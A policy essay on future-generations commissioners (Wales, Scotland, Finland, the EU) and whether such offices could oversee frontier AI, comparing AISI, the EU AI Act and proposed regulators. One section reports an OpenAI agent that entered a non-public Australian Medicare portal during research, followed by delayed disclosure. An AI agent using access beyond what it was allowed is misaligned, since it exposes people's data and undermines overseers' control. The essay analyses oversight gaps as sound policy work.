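Politicians may not realise how many people support protecting future generations. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Fiore, Law and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries have done little to protect future generations partly because people underestimate how many others support the idea.

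### The Welsh argument about "teeth"

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee heard repeated complaints in its 2025–26 inquiry that the Well-being of Future Generations Act lacks effective enforcement. The critics included Calvin Jones, Race Equality First, Rewilding Britain and the Wales Council for Voluntary Action. The Welsh Local Government Association was perhaps the most persuasive critic, because its own members could face penalties. It complained that the Act sets no consequences when a policy fails to advance the well-being goals. Wales Environment Link argued that advice had been important while public bodies were learning their duties, but that the reliance on advice had to change.

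Witnesses suggested letting the commissioner issue directives and refer bodies that break the Act to an independent process led by an ombudsman. The committee cites Professor Luci Attala and Walker's own written evidence for these ideas. Climate Cymru and Race Equality First wanted the commissioner to be able to start a legal challenge if a decision conflicted with the Act and the body was taking no reasonable steps to fix it.

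The Welsh NHS Confederation, Vale of Glamorgan Council, and witnesses from Natural Resources Wales and Public Health Wales preferred the existing approach. They feared that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with mere compliance. A health board that expects a lawsuit might pay lawyers to write a paragraph on each of the five ways of working, and stop telling the commissioner's staff about its problems. These organisations have an interest in avoiding sanctions, but their concern is reasonable. Walker partly agreed and wanted any new enforcement to preserve the Act's emphasis on shared responsibility.

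Several people with less to lose from tougher enforcement also preferred changing the culture. Jane Davidson saw the Act as a constitutional framework and opposed individual penalties, although she wanted more section 20 reviews. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, and Sophie Howe both supported the current model, but Howe wanted a few changes to the Act, including a power for commissioners to go to court when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review.

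Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, warned the committee against creating an overly powerful commissioner. They said the Israeli commissioner's considerable powers, including the ability to delay legislation, had ultimately led to the end of the post. But the Israeli commissioner had no legal power of delay, which weakens the warning.

Jane Hutt, then the responsible minister, said the government had intentionally not given people enforceable rights under the Act, and she saw no need for more enforcement. Her official confirmed that the government had not considered the proposals witnesses had made to the inquiry. Hutt then conceded that a future review of the Act could usefully include them.

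The committee found opinion fairly evenly split. It worried that much stronger enforcement would change the relationship between the commissioner and public bodies, "possibly in a detrimental way". But it thought weak accountability damages public trust, and members of the public had told it the Act was not improving their lives. It therefore chose what it called an evolutionary approach.

Its Recommendation 7 calls on the next Welsh Government to strengthen accountability and "consider" letting the commissioner start legal challenges, but does not propose a power to issue directives. A judge would decide each case, so the commissioner would not become a regulator who gives both orders and advice. The recommendation asks ministers only to consider the change, but the power would be broad. The commissioner could challenge any decision "contrary to the principles and goals of the Act", without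 a section 20 review beforehand and without Climate Cymru's condition that the body was failing to fix the problem.

### What could a judge decide?

In a judicial review, a judge asks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best choice. Caer Smyth thought that a judge could probably review the procedural duty to take account of ministers' guidance, as well as the procedural duty to take account of the five ways of working.

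Suppose a council decides to close its swimming pool. A judge could examine whether the council had considered future demand, involved the people who swim there and taken the guidance into account. If the judge found that nobody had looked beyond this year's budget, the judge could cancel the decision. The council could then repeat the process properly and still close the pool.

This can still be useful. Smyth noted that environmental impact assessment rules have a similar limit and that courts have long enforced them. Starting again takes time and money, so officials have a reason to do the work first. The new evidence might sometimes change their minds.

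Judges would find the Act's goals harder to apply than the principles. To rule that closing the pool was contrary to "a healthier Wales", a judge would have to weigh the benefits of exercise against the council's other possible uses of the money. Courts normally leave such choices to elected councillors, and ministers have already treated the seven goals as ones to balance against each other. The part of Recommendation 7 about goals may therefore achieve less than the part about principles.

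The deadline for judicial review could also cause problems. Claimants in Wales usually have to start a case promptly, and within three months at most. A section 20 review would probably take longer, so the commissioner might have to sue before finishing the investigation. Howe's version largely avoids this, because the commissioner would challenge the body's later response to the review. The judge would also have a specific recommendation and the body's published reasons to examine.

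### Three ways to strengthen an advisory office

Several powers fall between giving advice and issuing orders. In each example below, someone other than the commissioner makes the final decision.

| Design | What it adds | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger duty to respond, with a deadline, a parliamentary hearing and a progress report a year later | Public pressure, and a record of whether bodies kept their promises | Polished excuses and more paperwork |
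| Standing in court after a formal review | A binding ruling by a judge | Legal costs, defensive record-keeping and harmful precedents |
| A 30-day delay, available once per bill and subject to override by parliament | Time for the press and opposition to study an objection | Resentment, and a near-veto just before an election |

A stronger duty to respond is the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse if it fails. In Wales it would provide the formal follow-up to section 20 reviews that Howe asked for. But the low rate at which the Climate Change Committee's recommendations are accepted suggests that better responses alone may change little. The effect would depend largely on whether a parliamentary committee had time to question the people who wrote the responses.

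Standing in court could do more where the law is clear. The successful challenges to the UK's climate plans and Hungary's forest rules both relied on specific legal duties. Campaign groups in Wales can already seek judicial review, but they have to find the money and may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. A commissioner would bring knowledge of the Act and could use documents obtained during a review. But the office has a small budget and could afford very few cases, and losing an early one might encourage other public bodies to ignore the commissioner. A commissioner might also seldom use the power, as happened with Fülöp's right to sue polluters.

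A power to delay bills is harder to recommend. It could prevent a government from rushing a bill through before anyone notices its long-term harm, and Fairbrother's respondents liked compulsory debate even though the question warned that it might slow lawmaking. But the power would be most disruptive in emergencies and at the end of a parliamentary session, and Shoham thought that causing delays would antagonise everyone. Requiring a debate on the long-term effects of every important bill would provide some of the same benefit without letting one official choose which bills to hold up.

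None of these designs would have forced Welsh ministers to ring-fence money for prevention, because no law requires them to. A stronger duty to respond might have made their refusal more embarrassing, but a commissioner with standing to sue would have had little legal basis for a case. A parliament that wants better results on a particular subject may do more good by giving public bodies a clear legal duty than by giving the commissioner another power.

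### Scotland rejects an advisory commissioner

Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a bill in March 2025 to create a future-generations commissioner modelled on the Welsh one. The *Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* would have let the commissioner investigate, with access to witnesses and documents, and included a requirement to respond. It would also have made public bodies have "due regard" to the need to promote well-being and sustainable development.

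Two Scottish consultations drew mostly supportive responses. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Wellbeing and Sustainable Development (Scotland) Bill* (2025), 92% of respondents to Boyack's own consultation supported her proposal, including 38 of 39 organisations. When the committee examining the bill asked about a commissioner, 28 of 41 respondents were in favour. Some worried that the commissioner would duplicate existing bodies, and others that the post would lack powers of scrutiny and enforcement. These respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure public opinion.

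The Scottish National Party (SNP) government had considered a similar law, and in December 2023 it asked for views on a commissioner. It later decided instead to reform its National Performance Framework, a set of national goals. In August 2025 it called Boyack's bill "unnecessary" and argued that it would "disproportionately burden public bodies". The committee did not endorse the bill, and in early 2026 the parliament rejected its general principles by 91 votes to 25, with 13 members not voting. North Edinburgh News' *SNP vote down Boyack's Bill* points out that the SNP had promised such a law in its manifesto. The SNP held fewer than half of the parliament's 129 seats, so members of other parties must have voted against the bill too.

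By then the parliament had become tired of commissioners in general. In September 2024 its finance committee concluded that creating new ones could no longer be the default response to failing public services or calls for a champion. The parliament then agreed to a moratorium on new commissioners while a special committee reviewed the existing bodies. That committee reported in June 2025 that some people saw a new commissioner as "a quick win for the Government" or a way for a member to promote a favourite cause.

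The review proposed strict tests for any new body. It should be created only if other options, such as giving ministers new duties or existing bodies more powers, have proved insufficient. It should fill a permanent gap across the public sector, and its work should require independence from government. Its supporters should also be able to show how it will deliver measurable public value, which is difficult when nobody has properly evaluated the Welsh office. In September 2025 the parliament agreed that it should not add any new "advocacy-type" bodies to those it supports.

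The vote is evidence against Beckman and Uggla's expectation that parliaments will more readily accept an office that cannot compel anyone, though we can't tell from a single refusal how members would have treated a stronger office. A commissioner who could bring cases that nobody else brings might more easily show that the post fills a gap. But even the commissioner's proposed power to issue guidance without parliamentary scrutiny had worried one committee, and the government was complaining about the burden on public bodies, which stronger enforcement would have increased.

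## What have these offices done about artificial intelligence?

The Welsh office seems to be the only future-generations office that has done much about AI. Its most visible action came in November 2026, when the commissioner, Derek Walker, called for a pause on approving new AI data centres, mainly because of the energy and water they use. He had earlier recommended a commission on how AI will affect jobs and public services, but the previous Welsh Government declined to set one up. He does not appear to have addressed the dangers of frontier models themselves, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping someone to make a weapon.

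### A slow start in Wales

Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030 made AI and digital technology an area of focus. Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), which quotes the strategy, mentions hopes for better healthcare, transport and education, and for AI to support human rights and fairness. The worries it mentions are mostly about Wales being unprepared. For example, almost one in five people lacked basic digital skills.

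The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales gave AI less space than food, another area of focus, in two recent annual reports. The contents list of the *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) includes a section on food but none on AI. A year later, the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) had a three-page section called "AI & the Future" and a five-page section on food.

Walker's online summary of the same year, *A year of impact powering change*, lists several results on food, such as an increase from six to 18 in the number of councils in a scheme to put Welsh vegetables in school meals. The summary does not mention AI. Commissioners usually publicise their successes, so the AI work had probably produced few successes by the summer of 2026.

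The office also gave expert advice on 492 occasions, according to the summary, which does not break them down by subject or name any public body that received advice on AI. The office has to do its AI work with the same small budget and staff it uses for everything else.

### The AI commission that Wales did not get

One of Walker's 50 recommendations in 2025 was about AI. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A Well-being Economy* recommends that the Welsh Government set up a commission to examine AI's impact on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and to set a national direction for using it responsibly. A council considering software to rank housing applications, for example, could have looked to the commission's work for guidance on whether and how to use it.

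The Welsh Government answered "Not applicable" in its *Annex 1* (2026). This is odd, since the recommendation was addressed to the government and asked for something within its power. In practice, the answer was a refusal. The government gave every other recommendation on the economy at least a promise of positive consideration or an expression of support.

The Welsh Government's reason was that it already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had helped to write ethical guidelines on AI for public bodies. That is a fair objection to creating a second body, but an advisory group is not the same as a public inquiry. *Strategic AI Advisory Group meeting* (2026), the government's notes of the group's March meeting, lists attendees including people from universities, the Wales TUC, Microsoft and other technology companies, but nobody from the commissioner's office.

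Ministers were also relying on the group for advice on different questions. In January 2026, a member of the Senedd asked how Wales was preparing for AI data centres' water use. The minister replied that the group would advise on responsible use of AI tools, including their environmental impact, and that officials were discussing cooling technology with data centre operators (Senedd, *WQ98006 (e) Tabled on 15/01/2026*, 2026).

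The Act may have influenced the group more than the commissioner did. The Welsh Government's *Strategic AI Advisory Group meeting* (2025) reports that members who saw a draft national AI plan in September 2025 recommended making sure that it complied with the Act. They could have done that without prompting from Walker, because the Act already applied to the government.

### Why Walker called for a pause on data centres

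Developers want to build far more data centre capacity in Wales than it has now. Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* summarises *Data centres in Wales* (2026), a briefing by the Senedd's researchers. Wales had an estimated 154 megawatts (MW) of capacity in 2024. The proposals include two sites in Cardiff of about 150 MW each, 200 MW in Newport, 349 MW on Anglesey and around 600 MW in Bridgend. Together they would add more than nine times the 2024 capacity.

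The UK Government supports this growth and has designated AI Growth Zones in north and south Wales. It expects the southern zone to attract about £10 billion of investment and support at least 5,000 jobs. The jobs figure includes construction work, and a finished data centre needs few staff. The zone could require over a gigawatt of electricity by the early 2030s, about 13% of Wales's generating capacity in 2024.

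Walker asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards in place. According to Price, Walker said politicians had focused on the economic benefits and talked much less about the long-term effects on energy, water, climate commitments and nearby communities. He also expected AI to play an important role in Wales's future and welcomed responsible investment, so he was not asking for a permanent ban.

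He set out nine things he wanted. They included:

- guidance on how the Act applies to AI infrastructure;
- published assessments of the effects on water, energy, land, wildlife and equality;
- an estimate of the combined climate impact of all the projects, since each one might look acceptable on its own;
- early involvement of local people;
- local jobs, training and supply chains;
- ways to use the waste heat.

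To support the call, Walker published a poll he had commissioned from Beaufort Research. It found that 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the impact of AI data centres on resources such as water and energy, including 29% who were very concerned. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of people want a pause, because someone can worry about water and still want the jobs.

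### What happened after the call

The call was ordinary advice, made outside a section 20 review, so ministers did not have to follow it or give formal reasons for refusing. They do have the power to act on it. Councils decide most planning applications, but ministers can "call in" an application that raises issues of more than local importance and decide it themselves.

The Welsh Government replied that it was developing a planning policy for data centres and would publish an update, with the main principles, before the end of 2026. It did not offer a pause, and said existing planning and environmental rules would apply in the meantime. The policy would meet part of Walker's request, but ministers described it as work already in progress, so his public call can't have prompted it. He had also raised his concerns with them directly, which may have had some effect.

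Ministers had already intervened in one case on 11 November, when they called in the application for a data centre on a park-and-ride site in Cardiff less than a day before councillors were due to consider it. In *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, Shipton (2026) reports that ministers thought the plan might clash with national policies on flooding, energy and transport. They also pointed to its environmental impact and to public controversy beyond the neighbourhood. Joe Carter, a local councillor who had campaigned against the project for 11 months, responded by calling for a moratorium on further massive data centres and argued that the Cardiff plan went against the Act. Walker's public call came later that month, so he was joining a campaign that others had started.

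CPRW, a Welsh countryside charity, backed Walker the following week. Its chief executive complained about secrecy and how little attention the projects' combined effect had received. But on 2 December Adam Price, the minister for enterprise and energy, announced that the government was discussing another data centre with a private investor, at a former opencast coal mine at Nant Helen. Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* describes the project as having huge capacity. A government preparing to pause approvals would probably have been more cautious about announcing such talks, although holding them is not the same as granting planning permission.

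The early press coverage was mostly favourable, or at least uncritical. Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, devoted almost all of its first report to Walker, two school pupils who shared his concerns, and the government's reply. Neither that article nor the one on CPRW quotes a data centre developer or an industry group.

A country can take up the issue of data centres without a future-generations commissioner. Scotland's parliament voted for national planning guidance on them in September 2026, months after refusing to create such a post. Wales may still end up with stronger guidance because of Walker.

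Walker may get further with a formal review. In the week he called for a pause, he launched a review of Wales's switch to renewable energy. This is probably Project Ynni, which Future Generations Wales lists as a section 20 review. If so, his recommendations will carry a duty to respond, unlike his call for a pause. The review would be incomplete if it ignored the possible extra gigawatt of demand from data centres, so it could produce better evidence on them than a poll can.

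### Data centres are not the same problem as frontier AI

Neither Walker's call for a "pause" nor his other recommendations addressed the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, though calls for a pause are also common among people who worry about that risk.

| Subject | What the Welsh commissioner has done | Government response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, water and land | Called for a pause and nine safeguards | Planning principles promised by the end of 2026, but no pause |
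| Jobs and skills | Recommended an AI commission; wants data centres to provide good local jobs | Declined the commission |
| Public services' use of AI | Recommended the same commission | Pointed to its advisory group and ethical guidelines |
| Loss of control over a frontier model | No public recommendation apparent | None needed |
| Help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons | No public recommendation apparent | None needed |

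None of the nine safeguards covers how the computers would be used. A data centre in Bridgend could reuse its heat, hire local people and run on wind power while a company used it to train a dangerous model. A pause in Wales wouldn't reduce that danger much either, because the company could train the same model in another country.

His choice of subjects makes sense given his job. A data centre needs planning permission from a council or from Welsh ministers, who all have duties under the Act, but a company can train or release a model without their permission. As a result, the best-known official speaking for future generations has spent his limited time on AI's local harms, although people born in 2060 would also have a large stake in the more extreme risks.

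The other national offices add little on AI. Israel's office closed long before modern AI existed. Hungary's deputy commissioner is best known for his work on water and forests, and Malta's Guardian has struggled to do much on any subject.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's Committee for the Future, which is a parliamentary committee and not an office, took an interest in AI earlier. It has published long forecasts of new technologies, such as a 2018 study by Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi of how 100 technologies, including AI, might change society by 2037. In 2021 it held a hearing at which members questioned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, more than a year before ChatGPT made such models famous.

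This work is much harder to connect to a law. The Finnish committee mainly supports other committees and examines the government's report on the future once per electoral term. *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, argues for a Welsh version and credits the Finnish committee with influencing policy on defence preparedness and conscription, but its account of the committee has no example involving AI. It does mention that parliamentary groups in Chile, Uruguay and Kenya are exploring AI's implications.

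Finland's parliamentary ombudsman has a clearer connection to legislation. In 2019 a deputy ombudsman criticised the tax authority for making automated decisions without an adequate legal basis. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had raised similar concerns, and in 2023 Finland introduced general rules on automated decisions by public authorities. The deputy ombudsman wasn't solely responsible for the rules, but could cite a specific legal requirement, which the Committee for the Future usually can't. The rules cover software that follows fixed instructions, so they have little to do with frontier AI.

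### The United Nations and the European Union

In the UN Declaration on Future Generations, adopted in September 2024, world leaders promised in general terms to use the benefits of new and emerging technologies and reduce the risks. The more detailed commitments on AI are in the Global Digital Compact, a separate agreement from the same summit. The Compact led the General Assembly to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular international discussion of AI governance in 2025, neither of which is a future-generations office.

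Follow-up on the declaration itself has been slower, with a review due in 2028. It is unclear whether the UN has a special envoy for future generations yet. *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* (Price, 2026) says the UN has "proposed" one, while Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* says the post has already been "created". Neither article mentions AI, and much of their wording is identical, so they probably come from the same press release.

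The European Commission has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, since December 2024. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport, and his work on AI is mainly about its effects on artists and the creative industries. He is a member of the EU's executive, not an outside watchdog. The Commission's AI Office, which is in a different commissioner's portfolio, is responsible for enforcing the EU's binding rules for the most capable AI models.

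## Could such an office oversee frontier AI?

An office with the Welsh commissioner's powers could not oversee the companies that develop frontier AI, though it could usefully criticise the government that is supposed to do so. It would have no right to examine a model, no staff qualified to test one and no authority to delay a release. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has far more money and expertise than any future-generations office, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

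### What oversight involves

To oversee frontier AI, an office would first have to find out what the companies are building. A commissioner could read their published safety reports, talk to former staff and write to them with questions. But the Welsh commissioner can demand information only from public bodies, so a company could ignore the questions or reply with a press release. Companies do send representatives to Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session on 13 October at which MPs heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and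 Security Bill*, the inquiry also heard that contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. An advisory office could listen to these staff, but it could not protect them if they spoke up.

Testing models takes specialists. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its research leaders have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Welsh office has 27 people for all its work. It could pay a university to test models already on sale, but the results would come too late to affect their release. The tests could also miss risks in the versions companies use internally, which sometimes lack the usual safeguards.

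Test results can't settle whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose engineers estimate that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic, and a good chance of speeding up cancer research. Ministers would have to decide how much weight to give each. If they discounted future harm at 3% a year, £100 of damage a century from now would count as about £5 today. A commissioner wouldn't need access to the model to challenge that rate, or to argue that irreversible harm needs a separate rule. This is probably the part of AI oversight best suited to a future-generations office. Ministers would still make the decision, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that they should, because they are accountable to Parliament.

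Stopping a release requires legal power over the developer. An advisory office could ask a company to wait, and tell the press if it refused. Even a binding order might not achieve much, because firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the committee points out. The UK could keep a service off the British market, but the company could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere. If the company published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone could copy them, and no regulator could reliably get them back.

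Incidents require speed and discretion. A section 20 review takes months, while a ministry with an intruder in its systems needs help the same day. Publication, the commissioner's main sanction, can also make an incident worse by revealing an unfixed flaw to other attackers. The UK government is instead setting up a specialist team, with funding that would run the Welsh office for 25 years. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

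Checking the government's own policy is much closer to what these offices already do. A commissioner could compare ministers' promises with their spending, demand documents and come back to the subject every year. Some of the documents would be secret, so the office would need staff with security clearance and a law setting out what they could see. Wales has the further problem that AISI and national security are the responsibility of the UK government, which the Welsh Act does not cover.

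### AISI has the money but no law behind it

The UK government founded AISI in 2023 to test advanced models and research their risks. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's US counterpart gets about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of AISI's budget. This implies that AISI gets about $80 million (roughly £60 million) a year, nearly 40 times the Welsh office's £1.6 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

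The money has bought expertise that companies seem to respect. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the institute has no right to that access. The United States blocked foreign testers from its companies' models, and AISI had resumed testing by mid-October (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). So a foreign government could interrupt the work of the UK's best-funded AI watchdog without any change in British policy.

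*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, states that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will let the institute see a model before release, tell it about incidents or act when its assessment differs from theirs. Like the Sustainable Development Commission, the institute has no founding act, so it is legally less secure than the small Welsh office.

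AISI has still had some success as an adviser. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. In the letter, AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham said an international agreement on AI would be the main goal of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

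Burnham had other reasons besides the letter. A cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also asked little of the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he "asked" them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. The institute published the letter because Burnham told it to. The Welsh commissioner doesn't need a minister's permission to publish advice, and an AI adviser who expects to disagree with the government would want the same freedom.

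### What the European Commission and Illinois can require

The European Commission has most of the powers that AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can tell a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

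These powers apply to American companies because they cover any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A company could avoid them by staying out of Europe, but it would lose many customers. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is a more serious gap. Some recent incidents involved unreleased models in internal tests, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could have intervened. The Commission's powers are also only four months old, too new to judge by results.

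The Act also provides for an advisory body, a scientific panel of independent experts that can send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers. The panel would be a more realistic template for a future-generations office than the Commission, though panel members need technical knowledge that a typical future-generations commissioner lacks.

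Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Audits could help a small office, which could read the results and ask ministers how they would respond to any warnings. The state also wouldn't have to employ all the engineers itself. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will have a commercial reason to be lenient. The requirement also starts late for a technology that the British prime minister thinks is near a tipping point.

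Two parliamentary committees want the UK to have a regulator as well. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. According to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a single statutory body that would oversee AI in every sector and could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam and colleagues warn that one body might lack the specialist knowledge to regulate both healthcare and legal services. Burnham's announcement on 30 November did not include a new regulator.

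| Body | Legal basis | Access to unreleased models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh commissioner | 2015 Act | None | None |
| AISI | No act of its own | If the developer agrees and the US government doesn't object | None |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | Limited, because most testing before a model reaches the market is outside the Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall models on the EU market |
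| Regulator that MPs proposed in November | None yet | Could require independent verification of safety claims | Could pause risky training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend services |

### The Medicare breach, date by date

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. It told the government about the breach on 10 September, about 12 weeks after it happened.

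If Australia had had an office with the same powers as the Welsh one, it could have reviewed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, but not OpenAI. The dates in the table come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the office could have done |
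|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opened the files | Nothing, since no one in government knew |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | Ask OpenAI whether its agents had entered Australian systems, with no right to an answer |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | Nothing, unless Services Australia passed on the warning |
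| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the security flaw | Offer advice in private, if the agency had told it |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out | Ask why this had taken nine days |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public | Open a formal review and demand the agency's records |
| 6 October | OpenAI answered questions at a parliamentary hearing | Suggest questions to the committee |
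| 23 November | The government released the emails and texts after a senator's request | Publish its own findings, if it had finished in time |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently hadn't recorded what had happened. For another 29, it had a record but didn't tell the government. The future-generations office's legal powers would have applied only to the last nine days, when the delay was inside the government. Even then, the office would have had to be careful about publishing anything before Services Australia fixed the flaw.

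The office could have done more good before June. A review of whether Services Australia was ready for AI agents might have recommended better security or a single contact point for AI companies. The agency had room to improve, since almost 36 hours passed before anyone there noticed OpenAI's email. But it would have had to accept the recommendations and carry them out in time, and these offices' records give little reason to assume it would have.

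Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person at the parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He told the committee that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. That may be the most useful admission the committee obtained, because it shows that Australia was relying on the company to report itself.

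At the hearing, OpenAI also promised on the public record to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and to update them regularly. It said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. This is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), which adds that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear.

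The hearing probably didn't cause most of these changes. OpenAI had apologised in a blog post the week before. It had also started monitoring its training models in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Public anger and the company's own embarrassment may have been enough to prompt the changes. The committee also got no independent check of what OpenAI told it. Nor could it verify Anthropic's statement at the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

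An advisory office could have held its own hearing, but Kwon might not have flown from the United States to attend. Parliament can pass laws that affect OpenAI's business, and the Australian government was already considering mandatory reporting. AI safety legislation is likely in 2027.

The case also shows that AI developers, not only victims, need a duty to report. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected in October that the government's new plans for reporting AI incidents might likewise cover only the victims (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Services Australia could not have reported a breach that it didn't know about. Under a 24-hour duty, OpenAI would have had to tell the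 government by 13 August at the latest, four weeks before the email. A future-generations office could have made this argument to ministers before the breach, without any access to OpenAI.

### The case for giving future generations a say on AI

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argue that people not yet born will probably vastly outnumber us, so their interests matter a great deal even if each person counts equally. They propose four remedies for governments' short-term bias: government research institutions that study the long term, assessments of how policies would affect future people, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative house for future generations.

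None of these is a commissioner, but a commissioner could help with the assessments. For example, ministers could be required to publish their view of how offering an AI company public land or a large contract would affect the chance of a catastrophe in the next 50 years before they make the offer. A commissioner could then criticise the assumptions, much as regulators and campaigners already do with environmental impact assessments.

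Jones, O'Brien and Ryan also began their comparison of future-generations institutions with catastrophic risks, particularly those from new technology. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms. Human extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and a permanent loss of control over AI would leave them unable to correct our mistakes. AI companies and today's voters would bear only part of that loss, so they have too little reason to pay to prevent it.

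Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reply to this kind of argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. If advanced AI could kill people within a decade, a minister can see the problem without a future-generations commissioner. On this view, governments lack competent risk management, and appeals to distant generations may make the subject sound less urgent than it is.

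This is a good objection, and it means that AI safety shouldn't depend on future-generations offices. But the interests of present and future people can still conflict. Delaying a powerful model by five years might slightly reduce the chance of human extinction but deprive some patients of a cure. The patients can vote, but most of the people who would gain from the delay can't, because they don't exist yet. There may be a good case for releasing the model anyway, but it would help to have someone in the discussion whose job is to argue for future people.

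### Watchdog, adviser or regulator?

Watching the government's AI policy would need the fewest new powers of the three roles such an office might take, and it would give the office plenty to do. For example, HM Treasury says the UK government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another part of the government tests those companies' models. The office could ask who negotiated the credits, what the companies expect in return, and whether ministers would feel free to restrict a model that their own scientists depend on.

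The best objection is that parliamentary committees already do this work, with more authority. Two of them produced detailed reports on AI between September and November 2026. A new office might add little beyond another report. The Scottish Parliament made roughly the same complaint about commissioners.

But committees have many subjects and few specialist staff, and they can struggle to get basic access. In July the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI. AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away at their party conferences. A permanent office could follow AI policy between inquiries and, if a statute gave it the power, demand documents. This may justify a small unit, though Parliament could put it inside an existing body, such as its research service or the national auditor.

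A statutory adviser would have more influence over particular rules. It could recommend, for example, the level of risk at which a company must stop training a model, and ministers would have to accept the recommendation or publish their reasons for refusing. The Climate Change Committee is a precedent, since Parliament turns the committee's advice on carbon budgets into binding limits.

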